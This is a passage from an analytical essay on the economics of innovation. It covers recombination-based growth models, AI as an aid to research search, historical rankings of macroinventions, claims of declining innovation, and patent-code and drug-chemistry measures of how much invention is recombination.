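In Weitzman's model, an idea either works or doesn't, which leaves out how much better one working idea can be than another. The electric lamp, for example, was valuable because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones instead assumes that combinations differ in quality and that the economy uses only the best one found so far for each purpose.

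Jones calls combinations "recipes". A cook who can include or leave out each of N ingredients has 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and 266 allow about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most recipes are poor. Jones repeats a story that when Romer presented such numbers at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

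To represent this, Jones treats the quality of each recipe as a random draw. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds some level q is e^(−q). This is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, meaning that very high values are extremely rare. After n draws, the best so far should be near the level that one draw in n exceeds. Setting e^(−q) equal to 1/n gives q = ln n, so the best draw grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. But if the draws are all the recipes from N ingredients, then n = 2^N and ln n = N × ln 2, or about 0.69 × N, so the quality of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients.

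The two effects offset each other exactly in this case. Every time the best quality rises by 0.69, the chance that another draw will beat it halves, so the next improvement of that size takes twice as many recipes. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so each ingredient raises the best quality by the same 0.69. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the best has a quality of about 14. With 40 there are about a trillion, and the best has a quality of about 28. If researchers increase the number of ingredients by 2 per cent a year, the best quality also grows by 2 per cent a year.

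Without the combinations, growth would fade. If researchers only doubled the total number of draws every decade, the best quality would rise by 0.69 each decade, which is a shrinking percentage of the existing level. The economist Samuel Kortum had shown in 1997 that a number of draws growing at a constant rate can sustain growth, but only if the distribution has a fat tail called a Pareto tail. In a Pareto tail, doubling the quality makes a draw rarer by the same factor at every level of quality. Jones wanted to avoid assuming such an unusual supply of excellent ideas.

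His result still needs a particular range of tails:

| Distribution of quality, from thinner to fatter tail | Best of n draws grows like | Growth in quality if n = 2^N and N grows at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | ln(ln n) | falls towards zero |
| Normal | square root of ln n | constant, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | ln n | constant, at the rate of N |
| Lognormal | e to the power √(ln n) | accelerates |
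| Pareto | a power of n | explodes |

Nobody has measured the distribution for all possible recipes, most of which no one has tried. Clancy suggests that it may be normal, because a technology's performance may be some kind of average over its parts, and averages of many random influences tend to be normally distributed. That is reasonable, but if the parts multiply one another's effects, the same reasoning gives a lognormal distribution, and in that case growth should be accelerating. Growth has been steady over the past century, which is some evidence for the distributions in the middle of the table, but only if we accept the rest of the model.

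Jones looks for separate evidence in patents. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of n earlier ones is about 1/n, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. When a new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, the new ones should include about 0.7 record-breakers on average. If the distribution has an exponential tail, each record beats the previous one by the same average amount, which is a shrinking percentage, so steady growth requires more and more record-breakers each year. In Kortum's model, each improvement is a constant percentage on average, so steady growth needs only a constant number of them each year.

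Patents to American inventors seemed to support Kortum's model, since there were about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 there were 186,000, or 390,000 including patents to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that growth would have had to rise eightfold for the model to fit. He also finds large increases in academic publications and in breakthrough patents, whose texts differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. But changes in the law may have made patents easier to get after 1980. Even if the counts are right, they suggest that the typical new idea is a small improvement, but don't show that people found it by combining older ideas.

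Jones also simplifies by assuming that the draws are independent. Two recipes that differ by a pinch of salt will be about equally good, so 2^N recipes contain far fewer than 2^N separate chances. Jones expects the result to hold if recipes quickly become less similar in quality as their ingredients diverge. It also holds at an opposite extreme, where each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others. The best recipe then contains every helpful ingredient, and its quality is again roughly proportional to N, but nobody needs to search through combinations to find it.

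N grows because researchers each add some number of ingredients per year. In the long run, N grows at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, so growth slows in Jones's economy, but not in Weitzman's, if the population stops growing.

### Who tests the recipes?

In Jones's model, adding an ingredient takes research effort, but evaluating the new recipes it makes possible does not. Someone who adds a forty-first ingredient immediately learns the quality of about a trillion new recipes. Jones gives several reasons why this might be possible. People can reject chicken ice cream without making it, and chess grandmasters often find the best move among a huge number of possible lines. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking recipes per researcher also stays roughly constant, so researchers have to spend time on only a few. Jones also quotes Poincaré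 on how the mind unconsciously filters ideas.

These answers make it plausible that people don't test every recipe. They give less reason to think that the filter can keep improving. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes a researcher must filter, whereas a chess grandmaster always plays by the same rules on 64 squares. Jones's model also requires the filter to be nearly perfect.

If each test did cost money, growth would slow. Clancy points out that the resources for testing grow at most exponentially, while the number of recipes researchers must test grows much faster. The quality of the best recipe would then rise only with the logarithm of the money spent. Both models reach steady growth, but Weitzman's researchers pay for every test and succeed at a constant rate per dollar, while Jones's search for free and succeed ever more rarely. Growth would slow if tests were costly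 and the success rate fell, and it would explode if tests were free and the success rate stayed constant, as in the first rows of Clancy's example.

Clancy thinks Jones's assumption may have been a fair description so far, perhaps because science provides a map of the possibilities, but that it can't hold forever. He therefore expects progress to depend on how quickly people can add resources for searching, including computers and artificial intelligence.

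### AI as an aid to search

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) includes such help in a growth model. If the world has A ideas, one researcher can reach only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher reaches 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1 per cent, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1 per cent. The share a researcher can reach shrinks as knowledge grows, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones named the burden of knowledge in 2009.

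A researcher with A^φ ideas within reach can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. The researcher turns these into discoveries at a rate proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well researchers can exploit a larger set of combinations. If θ is zero, the expression becomes ln Z, and the rate of discovery rises only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach. When that number doubles from 20 to 40, the rate doubles from about 14 to 28 in the model's units if θ is zero, but rises fivefold, from 30 to 150, if θ is 0.1. For the same reason, two researchers with different knowledge discover more as a team than separately when θ is above zero.

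AI tools that find relevant papers or reagents let researchers reach more of what people already know, which raises φ. Tools that predict which molecules will bind to a protein, or what a change in DNA will do to a cell, help researchers pick good combinations, which raises θ. A higher φ raises the growth rate permanently, whereas a higher θ raises it only for a time, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ returns to zero as knowledge accumulates. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year and they don't duplicate one another's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

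Their reason is that the number of combinations grows so quickly that it must eventually overwhelm any technology for searching them. Clancy illustrates the scale with the American patent office's classification, which has over 150,000 detailed subclasses. The number of ways to combine them has about 45,000 digits.

No computer could check that many combinations, but none would need to. A chess program doesn't examine every possible game, and a useful predictive model rules out most of a space without checking each combination in it. The size of the space alone doesn't determine whether predictions stay useful as it grows. Agrawal and colleagues also have a technical reason for assuming that θ falls to zero. They show that if θ settles at any value above zero, however small, the growth rate eventually rises without limit, and they regard a model with that result as broken. Because their model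 assumes that AI's contribution fades, it doesn't show that the contribution must fade.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later moved away from general recombination. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), they say that a model of combining ideas might suit AI with human-like general intelligence, but that AI was then mostly searching fixed sets of designs, such as molecules or protein sequences. In their new model, a predictive system ranks every design by its chance of success, and researchers test from the top of the list until something works or further tests aren't worth the cost. If a test costs one-hundredth of what a success would bring, they stop when the chance of success falls below 1 per cent. Better predictions bring more successes from fewer tests. Yet researchers may gain little from them without investing in laboratories that can carry out the tests, the same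 limit that Weitzman described.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into posing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They multiply the productivities of the four stages to get overall productivity, so a weak stage lowers the total. A weak stage is not a strict bottleneck, though, because a tenfold gain in any one stage still multiplies the total by ten. They assume that some work will need human judgment for about the next ten years, especially where data are sparse. If automated researchers could supply that judgment, the capacity to process ideas would depend much less on the number of people.

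### Elements and frameworks in the models

None of these models has a separate process that creates conceptual frameworks, and they differ in where elements come from. Weitzman's economy starts with some ideas and adds only successful combinations of them, so in Clancy's example every later idea descends from the first hundred ideas. The model leaves out effects that somebody simply notices, like Henry Round's yellow glow. The 2017 model of Agrawal and colleagues is similar, except that each researcher sees only part of the stock of ideas.

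Jones's model is more open, with a practically endless supply of ingredients. N is the number that researchers have already evaluated. New recipes can become ingredients, which is how Jones explains why nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. Other ingredients could be discoveries about nature. But the model doesn't distinguish between these two sources, so we can't use it to predict how growth would change if discoveries became scarce while recipes remained plentiful.

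*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) separates recombination from the search for new ingredients, using a model fitted to data on anti-allergy drugs. The ingredients are functional groups, clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. A firm can either acquire a group that is new to it or make another drug from groups it already uses. When Teng removes recombination from the model, both within firms and between them, growth falls by 80 per cent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The fall to zero partly reflects an assumption that firms looking for new groups will increasingly find ones that other firms already know. The model also leaves out new conceptual frameworks, such as a new theory of how allergies work, which would be neither a new ingredient nor a recombination.

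These models could still represent a new framework as a change in a number they hold fixed. After quantum theory, for example, engineers no longer had to test crystals blindly to find one that shone blue. In Weitzman's model, that would mean more successes per dollar, and in Agrawal and colleagues' model, a higher θ. In Jones's model, it could improve the filter but not change the distribution of quality, which Jones defines over all past, present and future technologies. Although it is hard to object to a fixed distribution over everything that will ever be possible, nobody could list those possibilities in advance. The claim that every idea is a combination had the same problem.

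Frameworks may therefore have contributed to steady growth without appearing in the equations. If theories kept making searches cheaper during the twentieth century, they partly explain the constant success rate in Weitzman's model, and recombination alone would not have sustained growth. In their 2023 paper, Agrawal and colleagues note that theoretical physics gave earlier inventors predictive tools that biologists mostly lack, and suggest that this is one reason productivity growth has been disappointing. They report that scientists hope AI will provide such predictions in biology, possibly before anyone understands why they work.

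## How have historians identified and counted major inventions?

Growth models count ideas or improvements, but they don't distinguish the few inventions that people remember as turning points. Many historians of the Industrial Revolution now identify these inventions using terms from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

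In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr used "microinvention" for a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique, and "macroinvention" for a radical new idea that, "without a clear precedent, emerges more or less ab nihilo" (out of nothing). His examples of macroinventions include the balloon, the spinning mule and gas lighting.

Mokyr argued that each kind needs the other. A macroinvention usually starts out crude. Edmund Cartwright's power loom worked, but its defects greatly limited its use until Thomas Johnson and later Richard Roberts improved it. Improvements to any one technique, in turn, bring smaller and smaller gains, and they would eventually stop without new techniques to improve. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021) point out in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* that many historians use this to explain why productivity growth sped up only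 from the early 1820s, even though the famous machines mostly date from the second half of the eighteenth century.

Mokyr also argues that microinventions respond to prices and markets, while macroinventions depend largely on luck. The economic historian Robert Allen disagrees about the role of luck. He argues that wages in Britain were high and energy was cheap, so inventors and their backers had good reason to pay for the long experiments that labour-saving machines required.

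If the spinning mule counts as a macroinvention, then some macroinventions are recombinations of existing ideas rather than new conceptual frameworks. Samuel Crompton's mule, so named because it was a cross, combined the moving carriage of James Hargreaves's spinning jenny with the rollers of Richard Arkwright's water frame. In *Innovation as economic history*, Nuvolari (2026) quotes the historian Donald Cardwell, who wrote that the textile machines of the period used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes". But Nuvolari also compares macroinventions to the start of a new "technological paradigm", a term that other writers adapted from Kuhn for the assumptions engineers share.

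It also had two clear precedents. This points to a wider objection, that apparent leaps tend to look more gradual once historians study what came before them. In gas lighting, Mokyr counts Philippe Lebon's "thermolamp", patented in France, as the macroinvention, and William Murdock's retort and Samuel Clegg's equipment as microinventions. But in the seventeenth century the English clergyman John Clayton had already heated coal, collected the gas in bladders and lit it. Citing the historian Leslie Tomory, Nuvolari and his co-authors doubt that gas lighting, a system with many components, had a single founding invention. Mokyr later accepted that a macroinvention may take several steps.

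The objection refutes the idea that inventions come "out of nothing", but it doesn't make all inventions equally important. Paper, cloth and fire were ancient when the Montgolfier brothers built their balloons, yet no one had flown in a balloon before 1783. Some inventions changed what people could do far more than others, whatever they drew on. This is a difference of degree, so it should be possible to measure.

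### A ranking of English patents

Mokyr himself thought that patent statistics from the period could not separate radical inventions from minor ones. Nuvolari and colleagues tried to do so for all 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850. They gave each patent three scores:

- the number of references to it in the engineering and legal literature of the time, which Bennet Woodcroft and his clerks had indexed for the Patent Office
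- the number of modern reference books, out of ten, that mention the invention
- the number of biographical dictionaries and similar sources, out of nine, that mention the inventor

They adjusted the scores for decade and industry, since writers cover some periods and trades more fully than others. Then they used a statistical model to extract the component that the three scores share, and counted the top 0.5 per cent of patents, about 65, as macroinventions.

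James Watt's separate condenser ranked first. Arthur, whose definition of a radical invention requires a new principle, specifically denied that the condenser was a radical invention. Nuvolari and colleagues treat the word "new" in patent titles as a sign of novelty, and it appears in 23 per cent of titles in the top group, against 9.6 per cent of the rest. Watt's title also uses the word, but it describes a method of "lessening the consumption of steam and fuel" in existing engines. The ranking seems to measure how important people have thought an invention was, and an important invention can have an obvious precedent.

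The results support parts of both Mokyr's and Allen's views. The number of macroinventions varies from year to year about as much as it would if they arrived independently of one another, whereas microinventions bunch together and rise with national income. This is what one would expect if luck governs macroinventions, although 65 of them in 151 years are too few to rule out mild bunching. Allen was right that macroinventions more often saved labour. Of those patented before 1800, 38 per cent (only 13 patents) did so, compared with 15 per cent of all patents. But professional engineers were unusually likely to make macroinventions, which is evidence against his suggestion that outsiders to a trade made most of them.

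Of the 65 macroinventions, 34 date from before 1800. The rate therefore rose from about one every three years in the eighteenth century to about three every five years in the first half of the nineteenth. But patenting grew much faster, so the share of patents that were macroinventions fell from roughly one in 60 before 1800 to one in 350 afterwards.

### Huebner's innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, made a much broader count and concluded that innovation had been declining for over a century. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Middle Ages from a chronology of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events per year by the world's population. The rate was highest in the decade around 1845. A smooth curve fitted to the data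 peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people, and falls to about 6 in 2000. Huebner estimated that technology had already reached 85 per cent of its economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

The limit comes largely from the choice of curve. Huebner compared exponential growth in the rate per head with a modified bell curve, and the bell curve fitted better. But a bell curve always falls back towards zero, so anyone who fits one will find a limit. He did not test a curve that declines for a while and then levels off.

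The decline depends on dividing by population. Suppose the world produces 30 major inventions a year. With 2 billion people, that is 15 per billion. If the population triples to 6 billion and the number of inventions stays the same, the rate falls to 5 per billion. By Huebner's figures, population grew from 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion during the twentieth century, so a constant count would have fallen by 73 per cent per head. Multiplying his fitted curve by population shows that the count actually rose, from about 20 events a year in 1873 to about 40 around 1980, before it also began to fall.

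Which figure matters depends on the question. Huebner wanted to know how innovative the average person is, so he was right to divide by population. For living standards the total matters more, because everyone can use the same invention. Even for Huebner's question, world population is an imperfect divisor, as he acknowledged, because much of its growth took place in poor countries whose people had little part in developing technology. He also noted that dividing by income per head would have made the decline steeper. Economists who study research productivity divide by research effort instead.

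To avoid the problem of poor countries, Huebner also counted US patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. This rate peaked in 1916, halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999, according to Reason's *Creative Accounting*. It has since passed the peak. The patent counts Jones cites work out at about 400 per million Americans in 1915 and about 570 per million in 2019. Even if easier patent rules explain part of the rise, the series is no longer evidence of a permanent decline.

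Critics mostly attacked Huebner's forecast. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) quotes a summary of the dispute in which the futurists Ray Kurzweil and John Smart expect technology to accelerate towards a "singularity". The physicist Ted Modis agreed that exponential growth can't last, but expected a long, slow decline instead of a plunge. A review quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggested that people may lose interest in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs. Huebner's data can't distinguish such a limit on demand from a limit on what people are able to invent.

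### Comparing Nobel prizes in pairs

A chronology gives every entry the same weight. Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to avoid this by asking scientists to judge the importance of discoveries. They published the results in *The Atlantic* in November 2018. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces their description of the physics survey, in which 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. A typical question was whether the discovery of the neutron contributed more to scientific understanding than that of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

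Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade it was made, not the decade of the prize, as Nanopolitan (2018) points out. A decade's score was the probability that a discovery from that decade would beat one from another decade. Each of the nine decades' scores rests on about 300 of the 1,370 comparisons, enough to show large differences.

In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s ranked highest, and the trend since then has been broadly downward. But Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century ranked above those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. The survey therefore doesn't show that major discoveries in general have become less important.

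Collison and Nielsen mainly argued that science was producing less for the effort put into it. The numbers of scientists and papers had grown enormously, while the prize-winning discoveries had at best stayed about as important. Clancy adds that the best discovery from a large pool should usually beat the best from a small one, so even a flat trend is a little disappointing. Jones reasoned the same way about recipes, and Clancy's point, like Jones's, depends on an unmeasured distribution of quality.

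The physics result probably reflects the arrival of a new conceptual framework. Quantum mechanics dates from the decades rated highest, and physicists have used its concepts ever since. That makes the work of those decades very important, but it may also lead physicists to favour it, since everyone surveyed had learned physics through those concepts.

### Recent work and the compiler's choice

The survey stopped at the end of the 1980s because there were too few later prizes to compare. Collison and Nielsen wrote that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes, and they called this "bad news for physics". The figure is too low. By 2018 the physics prize had gone to at least five:

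| Discovery | Year made | Year of prize |
|---|---|---|
| Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas | 1995 | 2001 |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 | 2011 |
| Neutrino oscillation | 1998 | 2015 |
| Graphene | 2004 | 2010 |
| Detection of gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 |

The next year's prize added another, for the first planet found around a star like the Sun, which astronomers had detected in 1995.

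Prizes now take longer to arrive. According to Clancy, about 90 per cent of the papers behind the science prizes before the 1970s were less than twenty years old when the award came, but by 2015 the share was closer to half. Recent discoveries may be less impressive, or the committees may be working through a backlog. Clancy doubts that the backlog is the whole explanation, because the committees can still move quickly, as they did in 2020 when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won for a gene-editing method less than a decade old. Either way, a list of winners will be missing some recent work that later committees will honour.

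Historians can use the English patents to check how well people judge inventions without hindsight. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving, has one reference in the literature that Woodcroft's clerks indexed. Jonathan Hulls's steamboat of 1736 has nine, although there is no record that anyone tried it. All ten of the modern reference books mention Kay's patent, but none mentions Hulls's. Across all the patents, the correlation between early references and modern mentions is only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Anyone judging 1990s inventions in the 2000s was in much the same position as those early writers.

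This lack of hindsight can also make recent work look more plentiful than it was. In Bunch and Hellemans's chronology, 37 entries are space shuttle flights, all from 1981 or later. Huebner argued that many such entries are minor improvements, so the true decline was steeper than his curve. He may be right about the shuttle, but the chronology could include too many events that made the news and too few whose importance nobody had noticed yet. The net effect on the count for recent decades is unknown.

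The choice of source also determines which kinds of invention can appear. Nuvolari and colleagues' ranking leaves out the balloon and the spinning mule because nobody patented them in Britain. Clegg's gas equipment and Charles Tennant's bleaching powder fall just below the cut-off, at ranks between 69 and 102, so a top 1 per cent would have included them. Einstein won the Nobel prize for his services to theoretical physics, and especially for the law of the photoelectric effect. The citation does not mention relativity, so a survey of prize-winning discoveries can miss the standard example of a new framework. Huebner thought a subjective list was acceptable if the compilers applied the same standard throughout, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply one standard to the printing press and the space shuttle.

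### Gordon's great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon studies how inventions changed daily life in the United States instead of counting them. He argues that the changes between 1870 and 1970 cannot happen again. In *The end of economic growth*, an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) attributes these changes to a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. No American home had electric wiring in 1880, and nearly every urban home did by 1940. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72, and travel went from the speed of a horse to nearly the speed of sound.

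Many of these changes "could happen only once", in Gordon's words, because they have a natural limit. Once every home has running water, there are no more to connect, and once most people have moved from farms to cities, few are left to move. He argues that since 1970 rapid progress has been confined to entertainment, communications and information technology, on which Americans spent only about 7 per cent of national income in 2014.

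Smil (2005), in *Creating the Twentieth Century*, dates the great burst of invention to 1867–1914, with a peak in the 1880s, the decade of power stations, electric motors, steam turbines and cars. This is close to Huebner's date of 1873, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three authors draw on largely the same list of famous inventions.

In Gordon's figures, productivity grew fastest in the decades after the inventions appeared. Output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.7 per cent after that. Growth was hardly faster in Smil's golden age than in the period Gordon finds disappointing. Gordon explains this with a delay that the economist Paul David described. Edison opened his power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electricity raised factory productivity noticeably only in the early 1920s. This is plausible,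 but if major inventions take four decades to affect productivity, slow growth in the 2000s is poor evidence about what people were inventing then. Gordon can answer that computers have already had their effect, since productivity growth roughly doubled between 1996 and 2004 and then dropped back.

Mokyr is the best-known opponent of this view, and he first disputes the measurements. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2017) argues that statisticians designed national income measures for "a wheat-and-steel economy" and that these miss much of the benefit of digital products and better medicine. This error can explain a slowdown only if it has grown over time, and he thinks it has. He adds that people are inconsistent if they worry both that machines will replace workers and that output per worker won't rise.

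In *Building Taller Ladders*, Mokyr (2018) also argues that technology gives scientists better instruments, which let them make discoveries that were previously out of reach. He is replying to pessimists who say that the easiest inventions have already been made. X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel-winning projects, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015. In an earlier VoxEU column, he wrote that solutions also create new problems for inventors to solve.

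Gordon is right that the great inventions can't be repeated, but this doesn't show that the remaining opportunities are smaller. Every invention happens only once, and others still followed the printing press. His evidence that opportunities have shrunk is mainly the slow growth since 1970. Mokyr's ladder argument is also incomplete, since better instruments don't guarantee faster progress if the remaining problems get harder at the same rate.

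*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Gordon, who is backing his own forecast, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on whether US productivity growth will average 1.8 per cent a year in the 2020s. Growth was about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026). Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7 per cent for 2025 and saw signs that investment in AI was starting to pay off, but told Fortune (2026) that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. His 2025 estimate almost matches the rate of Gordon's best half-century, but the boom that began in 1996 also looked promising and ended after eight years.

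## How much of invention is recombination, by the measures economists use?

To measure what share of inventions are recombinations, someone first has to fix a list of parts. *Scientific Creativity*, a paper on the psychology of discovery, cites a study of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could be broken down into a combination. That result is open to the triviality objection, which economists have tried to avoid by using lists of parts that patent examiners and chemists drew up for other purposes.

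### Codes on American patents

The longest of these lists comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners labelled each patent with one or more technology codes. Each code consists of a class and a subclass. For example, class 505 covers superconductors, and code 505/160 covers their use above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing equipment. There were about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) treats each code as a technology and each patent from 1790 to 2010 as a set of codes.

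They explain the counting with an invented example of five patents:

| Year | Patent | Codes | Codes not seen before | Set not seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | B | yes |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | none | no |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | none | yes |

The five patents contain five codes and four distinct "combinations": A, AB, CDE and E. The term is broader here than usual, because a single code counts as a combination the first time it appears alone, and patent 4 counts as a new combination even though all its parts are new. None of the four joins two codes that both existed beforehand.

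This oddity hardly matters in the real data. The office had granted roughly eight million patents by 2010, and these had nearly five million distinct sets of codes. There were only 161,000 codes, so at most 3 per cent of those sets can be single codes, and at most about 2 per cent of patents can have introduced a code.

Youn and colleagues found that 77 per cent of patents have at least two codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but that share has since fallen to about 12 per cent. About 60 per cent of new patents combined codes in a new way, while the other 40 per cent repeated an existing combination, and this ratio barely changed in two centuries. The number of codes grew in step with the number of patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. It had reached about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, and only about 11,000 codes have been added since. Youn and colleagues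 conclude that invention now proceeds almost entirely by combining existing technologies, and they see no danger of running out of combinations.

The 77 per cent may miss some combinations, because examiners coded only the features that made an invention new. A patent with one code may describe a machine full of familiar parts. The 60 per cent counts any change to the set of codes as a new combination. If an earlier patent has codes A and B, a patent with A, B and F counts as new even if F is a trivial detail. Longer sets are also more likely to be unique, so the growing number of codes per patent should have pushed the 60 per cent up. Something must have offset this, but we can't tell what from the codes. Youn and colleagues suggest that the steady ratio may mean inventors have balanced new combinations against old ones almost optimally. But the ratio can't show this because, as they acknowledge,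 they have no measure of how good the inventions were.

Some combinations also span more classes of technology than others. Before 1930, about half of patents with several codes had all of them in a single class. That share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 until it was about half again. The rise may mean that inventors turned to safer combinations, though a narrow range of codes doesn't make an invention minor. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, has 24 codes, 20 of them from one class.

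### Technology or examiners' habits?

If new codes really became scarce after 1870, inventors since then have relied on elements assembled by earlier generations. But the slowdown could also result from how the patent office kept its records. When examiners create a code, they also add it to older patents that fit. The office set up its nanotechnology class in 2004, for example, but the earliest patent now in it dates from the 1970s. Dating technologies by the first patent with their code therefore places many of them earlier than people recognised them. Technologies that examiners had not yet recognised in 2010 are missing.

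Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, tested how much this backdating matters for the main classes. They searched old manuals and reports to find out how many classes the patent office actually had at different dates. The number grew in a roughly straight line, by about 2.4 a year. But when they sorted the same patents into the classes of 2015, most classes seemed to appear in the nineteenth century, with a slowdown afterwards. Backdating alone can therefore produce the pattern that Youn and colleagues found. It may not explain all of it, because the 161,000 codes are mostly subclasses, for which Lafond and Kim could not collect historical data.

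Even in the archives, new classes became rarer relative to patents. Lafond and Kim estimate that the number of classes rises with the number of patents to the power 0.378, so doubling the patents adds only about 30 per cent more classes. The number of different words in a text grows with its length in a similar way. A novelist introduces fewer new words in the last chapter than in the first, even though English has plenty of unused words left. We should expect the number of new categories per patent to fall in almost any classification, whether or not nature has fewer useful effects left to find.

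Examiners also created and merged classes for their own reasons. In 1868 the Commissioner of Patents explained that some subjects had needed separate classes to divide the work fairly among examiners. Much later the patent office split up its organic chemistry class, partly because some subclasses had grown too large to search. Nineteenth-century examiners classified milk coolers and beer coolers separately, but later examiners put both under heat exchange. The office created almost no new classes over the last two million patents in the data. Radical invention may have slowed, or the office may have lost interest in a system it was about to replace.

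The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that most patents rearrange functions the patent office already recognises. The 1870 date and the sharpness of the slowdown in new functions may be due in large part to backdating.

### The parts of allergy drugs

Functional groups, the ingredients in Teng's growth model, give chemists a list of parts that doesn't depend on patent examiners. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two of them, an amide and a hydroxyl, attached to a ring of six carbon atoms. Teng used a standard algorithm to pick out the groups in 13,786 anti-allergy drugs from 310 firms. The drugs contain 1,044 different groups, and a typical drug has about five.

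Teng calls a drug novel if it has at least one group that no earlier patented anti-allergy drug had. It is a recombination if all its groups are known but the firm has never put them together in one drug, and a refinement if the firm has done so before. From 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were recombinations, 13 per cent were novel and 8 per cent were refinements. The novel share fell from 20 to 8 per cent over the period, while firms kept patenting about 650 new drugs a year.

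These figures also depend on how recombination and novelty are defined. A firm that copies a rival's combination is counted as recombining, because the combination is new to that firm. If only combinations new to the whole market count, the share of recombinations drops to 65 per cent. A group that is new to allergy drugs may have been used in heart drugs for decades. A novel drug also usually joins its new group to several old ones, so it is a combination as well. The fall in novelty may be partly due to gaps in Teng's database, which has few drugs from before 1985. Some groups in drugs from the early 1990s may look new only because the older drugs that used them are missing.

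Teng measured a patent's value by how the stock market reacted when the firm received it. Among drugs that went on to clinical trials, patents on novel drugs were worth 183 per cent more than patents on refinements. Patents on recombinations that borrowed a group from another firm were worth 95 per cent more than those on refinements, and patents on recombinations that used only the firm's own groups were worth 73 per cent more. The types ranked in the same order by citations to the patents. For drugs that never reached trials, the type made no clear difference.

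One likely reason for the premium is that a firm can reuse a new group in later drugs. The size of the premium is uncertain, and the gap between novel drugs and recombinations with borrowed groups is only about as large as the standard error of the estimate for novel drugs. Even if the figures are right, recombination accounts for most of the value. If the drugs that entered trials had the same mix of types as all the others, novel drugs would make up 13 per cent of the drugs and about 19 per cent of their total value.

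When Teng removes recombination from the model, growth first falls by 80 per cent, largely because about 80 per cent of new products in the model are recombinations at the start. Growth later falls to zero, which would not happen if chemists could keep finding unfamiliar groups at a steady rate. Even then, growth would involve combination, because in the model a firm that finds a new group makes a product by joining it to groups it already has.

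Teng chose allergy drugs because their molecules are simple and research on them was steady, which makes them easy to study but not typical. They account for roughly 5 per cent of drug approvals in the United States. The method works for small molecules generally, which were 75 per cent of approvals at the main US drug-reviewing centre after 2000, but it leaves out vaccines, antibodies and other large proteins. These omissions matter even for allergies. In the 1960s immunologists identified immunoglobulin E, the antibody that sets off many allergic reactions, and this changed how doctors understood the disease. Omalizumab, which reached the American market in 2003, works by binding to that antibody, but it is not in Teng's data because it is itself an antibody. Outside chemistry, few fields have such a clear list of parts. The general pattern, that most new products use known elements and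 the exceptions tend to be more valuable, probably holds in other fields, but the percentages are much less likely to.

### Unusual references

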